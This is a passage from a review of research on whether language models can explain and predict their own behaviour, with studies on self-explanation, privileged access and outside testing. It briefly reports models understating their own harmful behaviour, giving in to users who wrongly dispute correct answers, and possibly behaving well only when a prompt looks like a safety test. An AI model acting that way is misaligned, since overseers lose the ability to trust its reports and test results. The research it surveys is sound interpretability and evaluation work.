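or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model.

In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One question described a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 responded in much the same way.

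Randomness in a model's answers also limits how much any explanation can help predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

CHIVE discards edits that change several things, while Mayne and colleagues compare real cases that differ in up to two features, to test whether an explanation captures how features work together. Their cases are realistic, but changing two features at once makes for a weak test of any single reason. If a patient's age and cholesterol both change, an explanation that credits age can appear correct even when the model uses only cholesterol.

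Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the kinds of task differ. A decision about a patient with ten listed features has a limited number of possible reasons, and a sensible one is often right. CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour, so the sensible reason is more likely to be wrong. Its predictors also read the model's full response, so an explanation can add less.

### Do models have privileged access to their own workings?

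People can tell that they are hungry without watching how they behave. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. If language models have it, their explanations could contain information that no outsider could get from the text. The usual test gives two models the same evidence, then compares the first model's account of itself with the second model's account of the first.

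| Study | Task | Model on itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Predict whether removing a hint changes the answer, and to what | 83.4% correct | 58.1% correct |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a decision so that others can predict similar ones | 30.2–35.9% gain | 28.0–33.2% gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs | No better | As good |

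The strongest evidence in favour comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained two models to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hints. After training on the same examples, a copy of Qwen3-8B was right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time.

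A copy of Qwen could have this advantage over Llama without any record of why the hint changed Qwen's answer. The copy can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out the exam question as Qwen would, whereas Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation, that difference is only about one more correct prediction per hundred. The other models' explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the rest may come from the private reasoning that many models write before answering, although the Gemma models, which don't do this, also had an advantage.

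Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on an equal number of claims about Llama. In both cases, the model that the claims described did no better than the other one.

Li's study used the same two families of models at the same size, so the task is more likely to be the cause of the difference. A copy of Qwen can work out one answer to an exam question, but in CHIVE it has to predict how an edit would change how often a behaviour appears across many long answers. A model that has to say Yes or No at once can't write those answers first. Karvonen and colleagues offer two other possibilities. The effect may be fragile, or both models may still have been learning how the target generally behaves, in which case an advantage might appear only with more training data.

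In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how a cue affected their answers, using explanations of each model's original behaviour as training examples. The training also changed that behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model usually gave the one that matched its new behaviour, even though the training examples described the old behaviour. It did so 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, and 63% of the time for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. The explanations matched the new behaviour in this way only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

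Questions about general tendencies give less support. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputed a correct answer. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of AI agents in general.

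*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Researchers had reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the model was guessing the temperature from the style of its text, and that a different model could do so from the same text.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable, which fits the evidence. People aren't reliable at explaining their own choices either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

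### What an outsider can do with text alone

An outside explainer that sees only text seems to be at little disadvantage compared with a model explaining itself. On the CHIVE claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, where 0.5 is chance. With any one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Self-explanation had its clearest advantage in Li's experiment, but only after training, and someone with only API access usually can't train the model.

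An outsider should therefore treat a model's stated reason as one hypothesis among several. They can reasonably ask the model why it refused, ask two other models why it might have, and test each proposed reason. Testing four reasons takes six versions of the prompt (the original, a reworded control and one edit per reason), or 180 answers at 30 per version. Li and colleagues, who are optimistic about self-explanation, also say people should check it against experiments when the stakes are high.

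Some reasons can't be tested by editing the input, because the edit would change other things too. For example, if a model behaves well because the prompt looks like a safety test, a tester would have to make the prompt look real without changing the request, the user or the consequences. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a case where explanations are most needed, because nobody can check them by experiment.
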